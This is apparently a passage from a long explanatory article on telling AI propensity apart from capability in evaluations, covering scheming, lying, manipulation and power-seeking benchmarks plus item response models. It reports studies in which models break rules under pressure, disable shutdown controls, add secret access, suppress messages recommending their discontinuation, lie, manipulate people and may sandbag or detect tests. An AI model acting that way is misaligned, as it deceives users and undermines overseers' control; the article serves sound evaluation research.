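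To test propensity, the same evaluators give the agent ordinary jobs, such as writing a sales report, on a network that includes a server it has no permission to enter. The server holds data that would make the job easier, but the agent can finish without it. Nobody mentions breaking in, and the agent has only the tools it will have in real use. The evaluators run many different jobs several times each and report how often the agent tries to get into the server.

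| | Capability test | Propensity test |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell the model to do the harmful thing | Assign another job and do not mention the harmful thing |
| Tools | Whatever the attackers of concern could obtain | Whatever the model will have in deployment |
| Realism | The task has to be as hard as the real one | The choice also has to look real to the model |
| Sampling | Repeat and improve until performance stops rising | Cover many ordinary situations, in stated proportions |
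| Score | The best success rate, with the number of attempts | The share of chances in which the model makes an attempt |
| What a null result may mean | The model lacks the skill, or the elicitation was too weak | The behaviour is rare, or these situations do not bring it out |

Realism is harder to achieve in a propensity test. A locksmith who can open a lock in what she knows is a classroom exercise can open the same lock on a front door. But if she leaves a wallet untouched in front of a camera, that is weak evidence of what she does when nobody is watching. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, therefore threatens propensity tests most directly. The corresponding threat to capability tests is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

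Evaluators can build a capability test and a propensity test from the same scenario. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) does this for scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Each of its 400 scenarios gives an agent a short, harmless task and some files and tools. The researchers can add a long-term goal, such as self-preservation, or hints about how to pursue it. They treat a scenario without these additions as a propensity test and one with either of them as a capability test. Because the rest of the scenario stays the same, a difference in behaviour is easier to attribute to the additions.

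The researchers generated scenarios with a long-term goal and a light hint, ran four models on them, and kept only the scenarios in which at least one model schemed. This is a sensible way to study what makes scheming more or less common, but it can't show how common scheming is in ordinary use, because it leaves out every scenario in which no model schemed.

It is also debatable whether a scenario that assigns a goal but gives no hints tests capability. An agent told to secure its own future, but not how, can do so openly or covertly. If it acts covertly, that is evidence of a propensity to scheme for an assigned goal, but not of a propensity to adopt that goal without being assigned it.

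### One score for two different models

A bundled test measures only how often a model does the harmful thing. Suppose evaluators give two models 1,000 chances each to break into a server without permission. Model C tries 800 times and succeeds in 10% of its attempts, while Model D tries 100 times and succeeds in 80% of its attempts. Both models break in 80 times, so both score 8%.

| | Model C | Model D |
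|---|---|---|
| Attempts in 1,000 chances | 800 | 100 |
| Successful break-ins | 80 | 80 |
| Score on the bundled test | 8% | 8% |
| Score if skill rises to (or stays at) 80% | 64% | 8% |
| Score if retraining cuts attempts to 1% of chances | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Success rate for a criminal who gets it to try | 10% | 80% |

Model C needs retraining to lower its tendency to hack before its hacking skill improves. If its skill matched Model D's and its tendency stayed the same, its score would rise from 8% to 64%.

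Model D mainly needs limits on who can use it and which networks it can reach. Retraining would still be worthwhile, because the model makes an unrequested attempt in one out of ten opportunities. But even if retraining stopped these attempts entirely, a criminal who got the model to cooperate would succeed 80% of the time.

The company cannot choose a remedy from the 8% score alone, because many pairs of attempt and success rates multiply to 8%. Counting attempts as well takes little extra work, since evaluators who can detect a successful break-in can usually detect a failed one. They should still run a separate capability test, because a model's success rate may differ between break-ins that someone helps it with and those it starts on its own.

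### Giving every model the same ability

Evaluators can also make differences in skill irrelevant by supplying the skill themselves. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models simulated tools that appeared to carry out dangerous actions, such as making a pathogen more harmful. A model that knew no virology could still choose to call the tool, so such a test can reveal a bad tendency before a model has the ability to act on it.

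Each scenario has a task and two tools, either of which would complete it according to the instructions. One tool is safe. The other uses a dangerous capability, and the instructions forbid using it and describe the damage it would do. The 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation. Pairing each scenario with each of six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, resource shortages and threats to the model's own future, gives 5,874 tasks.

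Every correct call to the safe tool returns an error explaining that the fault lies in the underlying system, not in the call. The model can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. Each run starts with a stage without pressure. Up to 12 messages from increasingly senior people then add pressure, and each message begins a new stage. The model gets up to 12 turns at each of the 13 stages. The run ends if the model uses the forbidden tool, which counts as misuse at any stage.

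The researchers tested 12 models. They repeated the test after giving the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names, without changing the tools or the warnings about them.

| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | The same, with harmless tool names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
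| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Testing only without pressure would have missed a difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two look equally safe in the first column, but under pressure, in the second column, Gemini 2.0 Flash misuses tools more than six times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.

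It is less clear how much of the increase was due to pressure. The first column covers one stage and the second covers up to 13, so models had more chances to misuse the tool in the second. If GPT-4o had a 4.7% chance of misuse at every stage, it would misuse the tool in about 46% of runs (1 − 0.953¹³), almost exactly the observed rate. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives only 39%, about half the observed rate, so repetition alone is a poor explanation for that model's increase. For GPT-4o, over 90% of misuse came immediately after a pressure message, which is some evidence that the messages mattered. Replacing them with neutral reminders would be a better test of their effect.

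The effect of the tool names is easier to interpret, because renaming a tool changed neither the model's abilities nor the harm. Renaming tools, for example from "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode", raised o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the instructions still named the tool and described its consequences. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that models were relying on alarming words instead of reasoning about consequences. Ignorance of the rules probably does not explain most of the misuse, because in over 99% of scenarios, models answered that the forbidden tools were not allowed when the researchers asked them directly.

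None of these percentages estimates how often models would do such things in ordinary use. Even without pressure, the safe tool was broken, so a model could finish its task only by breaking the rules. It could also give up, which models did in about a fifth of the stages on average. The test therefore measures a real choice between failing and causing harm, but most jobs do not involve that choice.

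Sehwag and colleagues also found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between models' propensity scores and their general capability ratings, and concluded that the two are largely separate. This fits the conceptual argument for separation, but the correlation is based on only 12 models. If they were a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

The relationship may also depend on the behaviour. *CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 conversational scenarios and had an AI judge score them on 15 manipulative strategies. Four of the five models with the highest general ratings also had the four highest manipulation totals. The exception was GPT-5.4, which had the second-highest general rating. Better models may be more inclined to manipulate, or the judge may have given higher scores to more skilful manipulation, in which case the scores would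 partly measure ability.

### Finding out what a model knows before calling it a liar

Knowledge is the ability relevant to honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many supposed tests of honesty mainly measure how much a model knows.

One solution is to ask about the same fact in two ways, for example the poverty rate in the United States in 2020.

1. The researchers ask about it three times in a neutral way. If the answers agree, they treat the answer as the model's belief. For yes-or-no facts, they ask two further indirect questions.
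2. In a separate conversation, they give the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to write material for someone who would benefit from a different figure.
3. An AI judge works out which figure each response commits to, and a program compares them. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie. The researchers compare the belief with the true figure separately, as a measure of accuracy.

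They collected 1,500 such examples and tested 30 models. No leading model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Responses that were neither honest nor lies were evasive or came from models with no consistent belief. When the researchers checked 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

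Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). An ordinary truthfulness test could therefore have ranked many of the less honest models above more honest ones.

However, knowledge still affects the honesty score. Ren and colleagues calculate it as the share of all examples in which the model does not lie, and a model cannot lie about a fact if it has no belief about it. Suppose one model has beliefs about 50% of the facts and lies on 60% of those, so it lies in 30% of all examples. A second model has beliefs about 90% of the facts and lies on 50% of those, so it lies in 45% of all examples. The second model gets the worse score although it lies less often when it has a belief. This could explain part of the negative correlation. Dividing lies by the number of cases in which the model has a belief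 would fix the problem, and the researchers already record the cases without one.

Some prompts also ask for text that would mislead other people, such as disinformation. If the model lies in response, this may show only that it does what its user wants. Such compliance is also a propensity, but it calls for a different remedy from a tendency to lie to the user.

### Measuring attempts and effects in the same conversations

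An attempt at manipulation succeeds only if a person responds to it, so Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Their paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, reports the model's use of manipulative techniques separately from its effect on people.

Participants considered a choice about public policy, investment or health supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to the model, which had a covert goal of persuading them. For one group, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. For the other, they gave it no such instructions and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. Afterwards, they measured whether participants had changed their views and whether they would act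 on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

The propensity measure was the share of responses containing at least one of eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. An AI judge counted these techniques in the conversations about public policy, the only subject on which the researchers had checked its accuracy. The model used at least one technique in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when not.

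The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups' outcomes on public policy, even though the model used manipulative techniques more than three times as often when instructed to manipulate. On three of the four measures, both groups responded more strongly than the people who read cards. In other areas, instructions to manipulate did seem to make the model better at strengthening people's existing views about investments and at reversing their views about supplements.

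Appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less change in participants' views and actions, while maligning other people was associated with more change in their views. The researchers did not correct these results for multiple comparisons. Causation may also run the other way, since a model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure manipulative techniques and people's reactions separately, and their results support this. The two public policy groups would have looked much the same if the researchers had measured only people's reactions, even though one model manipulated far more often. Counting only techniques would have led them to overestimate how much the extra manipulation achieved.

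However, the two measures do not fit neatly into the arithmetic of Models C and D. Multiplying attempts by successes works only if the attempts caused the successes, and honest arguments may have changed people's minds instead. The researchers recognise this and call their measure persuasive efficacy. To measure the capability to manipulate, they would have to compare a model trying as hard as possible to manipulate with one using only honest persuasion.

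The 8.8% figure also comes from a model with a covert goal. Ruan and colleagues would classify a scheming test with an assigned long-term goal as a capability test, whereas Akbulut and colleagues treat their result as evidence of propensity. Both labels are defensible if the evaluator states what the instructions gave the model. The result shows how often Gemini 3 Pro used these techniques when it had a hidden aim to persuade someone, and is weak evidence of how it treats a user who asks it for advice.

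### Looking for power-seeking in ordinary work

These experiments provoke the behaviour or supply a reason for it. In SysAdmin, Azarm and colleagues gave agents routine work on a Linux computer, such as setting up a web server, and watched for power-seeking. To avoid counting agents that raised their privileges for a legitimate reason, they defined the minimum access each task required. An example of power-seeking would be an agent that set up remote access for a user and also added a secret way in for itself. Most of the tasks came from an existing test of skill, but the researchers ignored whether the agents succeeded and examined how they went about the work.

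The study tested seven models in four conditions. In one condition, agents were warned that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of the checks on their work. In another, they were warned that someone would review their work for shortcuts. Agents in the remaining two conditions got either both warnings or neither. Each model completed 10 runs of 10 tasks in each condition, for a total of 400 tasks per model and 2,800 overall.

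An AI judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%, as power-seeking. Human reviewers agreed about 40 of them. After adjusting for the judge's false alarms, the researchers estimated these rates:

| Model | Corrected rate of power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |

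Pressure had no clear effect on these rates. The judge flagged 14 of the 700 tasks with neither warning, seven with only the threat of termination, and 15 in each of the other conditions. The results probably differ from PropensityBench's more because of the tasks than the models. In SysAdmin the legitimate route could work and power-seeking was at most convenient, while in PropensityBench the safe route was always broken. This supports testing in both kinds of situation and reporting the results separately.

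To check that they could detect power-seeking, the researchers ran a positive control in which they told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its role and persist when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs, and human evaluators confirmed the results. A low rate in the main test was therefore not due to the judge being completely unable to detect power-seeking. But each run contained 10 tasks, and one obvious case was enough to flag the run, so the control does not show that the judge would catch a single subtle case.

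The correction for errors has a similar weakness. The reviewers first checked 51 tasks that the judge had not flagged and found no power-seeking. They sampled some more, again found none, and then assumed there was none in all 2,749 unflagged tasks. On its own, finding none in a random sample of 51 is compatible with power-seeking in up to about 5.7% of the unflagged tasks. That would be about 157 missed cases, almost four times the number they confirmed. The additional checks make this less likely, but Azarm and colleagues do not say how many more tasks they checked.

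Differences in ability affected the rates even though the scoring ignored success. Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparent power-seeking was confusion. It saw the names of later tasks in a queue, guessed what they involved and started work on them. Azarm and colleagues think its rate would have been lower if they had counted such hallucinations separately. Grok 4 Fast's rate of zero, by contrast, may be an underestimate. It usually gave up on a hard task after four or five turns and completed no more than 43% of tasks in any condition. Across all models, power-seeking occurred in 1.0% of tasks that took up to five turns and 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20. A more persistent version of Grok 4 Fast might behave differently because it would spend longer in the situations where other models misbehave.

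The low rates also depend on what counted as power-seeking. In some runs, the researchers sent the agent a security alert with the correct verification code, telling it to abandon its task. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts as attempts to trick it. Azarm and colleagues recorded these refusals separately, as resistance to goal modification. If power-seeking were defined to include resistance to correction, the refusals might count, and the rates would then be far higher. But refusing a suspicious message is often good security practice, so the refusals may show poor judgement about who is in charge rather than an inclination to resist control. Varying how clearly the alert was genuine would help distinguish the two.

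### What a zero shows

Grok 4 Fast had no cases of power-seeking in 400 tasks, but its true rate may not be zero. If a behaviour has probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often take as an upper bound the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 400 trials:

(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.75%

At any higher rate, the chance of seeing at least one case would have been 95% or more. For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n.

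At a rate of 0.75%, a million uses would produce about 7,500 cases. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 uses has a 67% chance of never appearing in 400 trials. To show with the same confidence that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million uses, an evaluator would need about three million independent trials with no cases.

The SysAdmin tasks were not independent. Ten tasks shared each conversation, so an agent that began cautiously may have stayed cautious until the end. If all ten tasks in a conversation always had the same outcome, Grok 4 Fast's 400 tasks would provide only 40 independent observations, and the upper bound would be about 7.2%, nearly ten times as high. The real figure is probably between the two bounds, but a result with no cases gives no way to estimate how similar the outcomes within a conversation are.

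Azarm and colleagues use 40 runs per model in their standard error formula, which is a reasonable way to allow for shared conversations. But the part of the formula that depends on those runs is p̂(1 − p̂)/40, where p̂ is the share the judge flagged. If the judge flags nothing, this part is zero and the estimate looks almost exact, so an upper bound is more informative for Grok 4 Fast.

More runs would not have solved every problem, because each run used the same ten tasks in the same order. If a quarter of all system administration tasks reliably led a model to seek power, a random set of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time, and repeating that set would not reveal the behavior. For a given budget, evaluators interested in a wide range of situations will often learn more from new tasks in separate conversations than from repeating old ones.

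Nobody is likely to run three million realistic agent tasks for every behaviour of concern. A practical alternative is to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in situations that provoke it, and how often those situations arise in real use. For example, if a model uses a forbidden tool in 10% of jobs where the safe route has failed, and the safe route fails in one job out of 1,000, we should expect about 100 cases in a million jobs from this cause. A few hundred trials would be enough to estimate the first rate, and a company could estimate the second from its records of how customers use the model. The combined estimate would still leave out any situation that nobody had thought to test.

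## Statistical models that estimate propensity and capability together

An observed rate of misbehaviour depends on the test as well as on the model, just as a mark of 70% on an easy exam may show less knowledge than 50% on a hard one. Psychologists handle this with item response theory, a family of statistical models that separates a property of the test-taker from the properties of each question. Researchers already use it to measure what AI models can do, and in 2026 one team extended it to what they tend to do.

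### Ability against difficulty

The theory treats ability as a hidden quantity, θ (theta), that we infer from a test-taker's answers. Each question or task is an item. In the common two-parameter form, which *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends as a foundation for testing AI agents, an item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a discrimination of 1, the chance is 88% when ability is two units above difficulty and 12% when it is two units below. A larger discrimination makes the curve steeper. Because ability and difficulty share a scale, evaluators can compare two models that took different tests and predict how either would do on a new item of known difficulty.

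The formula assumes that having more of the measured quantity never hurts, which is wrong for many tendencies. In the earlier choice between a certain $10 and two gambles, a timid model and a reckless one both miss the best option. A curve that only rises would give both low scores, although they err in opposite directions.

Researchers who study attitudes and votes encountered this problem long ago. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2026) describes a model from 2000 in which people can reject a statement "from above" or "from below", because their own view lies too far to one side of it or the other. Ignoring this and using a curve that only rises can make extreme legislators look like centrists, according to *pumBayes* (2025), which introduces software for analysing such data.

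### A band in place of a difficulty

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues apply the same idea to AI models. They give each item a lower bound l and an upper bound u, and a model is likely to succeed if its propensity θ lies between them. The basic formula multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

This product has two defects when the interval is narrow. For an item with bounds of 0 and 1 and a slope of 1, it peaks at only 39%, so even a model with the perfect propensity would usually fail. Dividing by the peak brings the middle up to 100%, but it also brings the edges up to 94%, and the bounds then no longer mark where a model starts to fail. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore make the slope steeper for narrow intervals before they divide by the peak. With r for half the width of the interval, the final version is:

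- adjusted slope: a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1
- P(success) = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

The chance of success is now 100% at the midpoint of any interval and close to 50% at its edges. For a slope of 1, the chance at the edges is provably between 50% and 56.6%.

On a scale of risk aversion, they give the choice between the certain $10 and the two gambles an interval from −3 to 1. With a slope of 1, r is 2 and the adjusted slope is e^(1/2), or about 1.65. The divisor is σ(3.30)², or about 0.93. At the upper edge, where θ is 1, the rising curve is almost exactly 1 and the falling curve is 0.5, so the chance of success is 0.5/0.93, or about 54%. Other values follow in the same way:

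| Risk aversion (θ) | Position | Chance of choosing the best gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | Lower edge | 54% |
| −1 | Midpoint | 100% |
| 0 | Inside the band | 90% |
| 1 | Upper edge | 54% |
| 2 | One unit too cautious | 17% |
| 3 | Two units too cautious | 4% |

The ordinary ability curve is a special case of this formula. If no amount of the measured quantity is too much, u goes to infinity, and so does the half-width r. As a result, e^(1/r) approaches 1 and the adjusted slope approaches a. The divisor and the falling curve also approach 1. The formula then reduces to σ(a(θ − l)), the two-parameter formula with l as the difficulty. An evaluator can therefore model capabilities and propensities in the same mathematical framework while still treating them as different things.

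The researchers estimate a model's propensity, θ, by giving it many items with known intervals and finding the value of θ that makes its pattern of successes and failures most probable. In a simulation with a true value of −1.5, this method gave −1.51. A cruder method, which took the point whose surrounding intervals had the highest success rate, gave −1.09.

### What happened when researchers told models to be biased

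Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested ten open models from six families, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. They measured four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and ultracrepidarianism, which means giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. They wrote a rubric for each propensity, with levels from −3 to +3, and used GPT-4.1 to assign intervals to 1,412 multiple-choice items based on these rubrics.

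The items were deliberately easy, so that models would seldom fail for lack of ability. In one item, a researcher chooses between $500 for certain, $400 for certain and a 75.2% chance of $515. The certain $500 is both the safest and the best choice, so a model should get the item wrong only if it is drawn to risk. GPT-4.1 assigned this item an interval of −1 to +3.

Each model answered without a system prompt and then under seven prompts that told it to be biased to different degrees. The measured propensity usually followed the prompt, with a correlation of at least 0.9 between instructed and measured levels in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. All 12 models reached 0.9 on colour, but only four did on sociability, where one model's correlation was 0.12.

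This is a useful check on the method but weaker evidence about tendencies that nobody requested. The prompt for strong risk aversion, for example, told models to take the safe option unless the risky one was worth more than twice as much on average. A model that obeyed was following a rule, and would probably have followed the opposite rule just as readily. A tendency that arises in training may be less consistent, appearing in only some kinds of situation, in which case no single value of θ would describe it well.

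Without a prompt, 42 of the 48 estimates were within one level of neutral. Some of the other six are hard to believe. Llama 3.2, the smallest model, scored as extremely fond of risk (−2.79) without a prompt, but as almost neutral (−0.27) when it was told to have an absolute preference for risk. It may have been bad at comparing the gambles, in which case its score partly reflects ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also describe o1 as leaning introverted (−0.94), but the standard error is 1.96, so the data are compatible with a lean in either direction.

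The scoring may contribute to such oddities. Each item has one wrong answer that a model biased in one direction would tend to choose. Usually there is also a second wrong answer, which either would draw a model biased in the other direction or is plainly inferior. But the estimate uses only whether the model answered correctly, so a model that gets almost every item wrong may fit either end of the scale about equally well. Recording which wrong answer it chose would often reveal the direction of its bias without further testing.

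### How much the propensity measures add

The researchers next tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They used 360 questions, each with a passage, and half of the passages did not contain the answer. A model that tends not to admit ignorance should do badly on that half. GPT-4.1 rated each question's demands on 18 capabilities and the four propensities, and a classifier used these ratings to predict success.

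They judged the classifier by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5. Results are available for nine models, each at three levels of instructed bias. With capability ratings alone, the average AUROC over these 27 cases is 0.667. Adding the rating for ultracrepidarianism raises the average to 0.683, with scores improving in 18 cases and falling in eight. Adding the other three propensities as well leaves the average at 0.683. This is reassuring, because a preference for red should not affect whether a model can tell that a passage lacks an answer.

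They repeated the comparison with 12 models on six existing benchmarks, including law school and college admission tests, none designed to measure propensities. When the classifier had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, the propensity ratings added only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. When it had to predict results on a benchmark it had never seen, they added 0.019 (p = 0.007), and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models. A gain of 0.019 means that the classifier would put about two more of every 100 pairs of a success and a failure in the right order.

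Replacing each interval with its midpoint made predictions on unseen benchmarks worse by 0.007 to 0.008, which further supports using intervals. For one of the three ways of rounding the midpoint, however, the difference could be due to chance. An item that demands perfect neutrality and one on which the propensity makes no difference both have a midpoint of 0, so the midpoint cannot distinguish them.

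The classifier received ratings of the questions but not the propensity that the researchers had measured for each model, so these gains are evidence only that a question's propensity demands help to predict failure. In their abstract, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also claim that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on other tasks, and that propensities and capabilities together predict better than either alone. But in their main results they compare the combination only with capabilities, not with propensities alone. To test the first claim directly, researchers would put each model's measured θ into the formula with the intervals of new items and compare the predicted success rates with the real ones.

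The fitting procedure also estimates only one propensity at a time, from items chosen so that ability hardly matters. It does not yet estimate a model's capability and propensity together from tasks that require both, as someone studying break-ins or sabotage would want.

### A battery of 28 propensities

Colour preference is a sensible trait for testing a method, but it poses little danger. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 28 propensities, drawn mainly from human psychology. They include competitiveness, conformity, Machiavellianism and two that concern power. "Need for power" is a tendency to seek personal impact or control, while "power" as a value is a tendency to regard status and control over people or resources as desirable ends.

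GPT-4o wrote 8,376 items from the rubrics, each with an intended interval. GPT-5.1 then rated every item without seeing that interval. Its ratings matched the intended interval exactly for 30.5% of items and were within one level of it at both ends for 83.2%. Among the 14 propensities with the most items (420 each), exact agreement ranged from 6.2% for psychopathy to 62.1% for cooperativeness.

The 83.2% is only 16.5 percentage points above what a rater would have scored by answering "−2 to +2" every time without reading anything. The six possible intervals occurred equally often, and that answer is within one level of four of them, or 66.7%. Errors of one level also matter, because raising the upper bound of the gambling item from 1 to 2 would raise the formula's predicted chance of success for a model with a risk aversion of 2 from 17% to about 52%. Both language models worked from the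 same rubrics, so they may share misunderstandings that comparing their answers would not reveal. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals have no ground truth and that researchers will have to judge the rubrics by how well they predict behaviour.

All six kinds of interval extend to one end of the scale, so each item detects a bias in only one direction. An item with an interval of −3 to +2, for example, should make only models above +2 fail. But if an evaluator enters −3 in the formula as a real lower bound, the formula predicts that a model at −3 fails about half the time, although nothing in the item would make it fail. The evaluator should replace such a bound with minus infinity, as some of the rubrics' own examples do.

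The battery has 216 items for each of the two power traits, but Romero and colleagues did not use them to measure any AI system. Even a high score would not establish the kind of power-seeking that matters for loss of control. A model might choose the controlling option in a written dilemma but never take extra permissions in real work. A model might also reject that option and still take extra permissions, particularly if they were useful for a task and it had no general preference for control.

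### Goal-directedness as the use of ability

Another approach estimates a tendency by working out what a model could have achieved and comparing this with what it did achieve. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a goal someone has given it:

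goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

A goal-directedness of 1 means the model made full use of its ability, and 0 means it did no better than acting at random. Suppose two models have to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and random choices would average 15 cm. Both models build towers that average 16.5 cm, so an ordinary test would rate them equally. The first model measures blocks so accurately that it could have averaged 18 cm. It gained 1.5 cm over random choices out of a possible 3 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. The second measures so badly that 16.5 cm is the best it could do, so its goal-directedness is 1.

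It is difficult to find out what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested each part separately. For the tower task, they asked models to estimate the height of a single block from noisy measurements, with no limit on the number of measurements. They recorded the errors, then simulated thousands of towers by adding errors of that size to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used the average height of the simulated towers as their estimate of the model's full ability. Other tasks required models to split blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers despite random disruptions, or to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

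Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. The most common failing was measuring too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and moved on without doing so. A system prompt telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level predicted from its measured abilities.

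The models ranked similarly across the tasks and in a separate test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, which is some evidence that the goal-directedness score describes a stable property of a model. The score was also distinct from skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

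Treating the shortfall as unused ability requires some assumptions. A model may do each part well but lack the skill to combine them. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that models nearly always understood how the parts fitted together, though on three of the four tasks some needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. Models may also hold back on the small tasks, which would make their full ability look lower than it is. Developers often train models to be brief, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity instead of the assigned goal.

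All the tasks involved blocks, and the team left out reasoning models because those models often invented the environment's replies, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that repeated failure may come from limited capability, and adds tests of whether a model's internal activity contains information about its surroundings and plans. Such tests could help distinguish a model that never worked out a good plan from one that had a plan but did not follow it.

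The measure covers only assigned goals. Customers usually want a high score, but it does not show whether a model would break rules to reach the goal or whether it has goals of its own. Everitt and colleagues consider excessive goal-directedness a precondition for an AI to pursue a long-term goal by unsafe means, so the score would be most informative alongside a test of what the model does when it can reach its goal only by forbidden means.

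### What a model of power-seeking would need

No published study appears to have fitted a two-sided curve to power-seeking. Two studies from 2026 supply some of what it would take.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models office-like jobs with a shortcut that involved, for example, disabling shutdown controls or taking another team's cloud credits. They recorded separately whether the model finished the job and whether it took the shortcut. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), including some variants in which the rules allowed it. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases.

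These results show why task success is the wrong input to the formula. When the official route is blocked, the shortcut is the only way to finish, so a power-seeking model would score better than an obedient one. An evaluator would have to count a run as successful only if the model stayed within its permissions. For example, a job might require an agent to request access to one folder while forbidding it to open any other. An agent too reluctant to seek access would fail the job, and one too eager would open forbidden folders, so the item's band would have both a lower and an upper limit.

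At the UK's AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, used a one-sided formula to study unsanctioned behaviour, such as an assistant suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing it. They varied 12 features of 11 test environments, collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, and fitted:

P(unsanctioned action) = σ(baseline + effect of feature 1 + … + effect of feature 12)

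Each combination of model and environment had its own baseline. The formula measures effects as changes in odds, so going from 1% to 2% counts as about the same effect as going from 33% to 50%. This suits rare behaviour better than a difference in percentage points does. Giving the AI a goal, or making its goals conflict with people's, increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of the cases where the effect was large enough to detect. Whether the action would achieve anything made little difference, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence against models misbehaving mainly for the sake of the consequences. They caution that this feature was often subtler than the others, and that they had to adjust the environments until misbehaviour appeared.

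Their formula has no term for ability, which matters little when the action is hiding a message. For a break-in, evaluators could use their formula to predict whether the agent makes an attempt and the two-parameter formula to predict whether the attempt succeeds. Suppose an agent attempts a break-in on 1% of ordinary jobs, and a blocked route multiplies the odds of an attempt by ten, which raises the rate to about 9%. If the agent's hacking ability is one unit above the target's difficulty, with a discrimination of 1, it succeeds in 73% of attempts and so breaks in on 6.7% of blocked jobs. A later version with the same inclination and two more units of ability would break in on 8.7%. To fit both formulas to the same runs, evaluators would have to estimate each target's difficulty as well as count the attempts.

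## How tendencies distort measures of ability, and the reverse

Statistical models like these are only as reliable as the counts evaluators put into them. Evaluators who treat a success rate as a measure of ability assume that the AI model tried and that it followed the rules. Those who treat a rate of misbehaviour as a measure of propensity assume that the model could have misbehaved and that it acts the same in tests as elsewhere. Recent models have given reason to doubt all four assumptions.

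### One model, three time horizons

METR measures the software skills of AI models by their time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It works this out by giving the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. eWeek explains in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) that the time horizon refers to how long a person would need, not how long the model runs.

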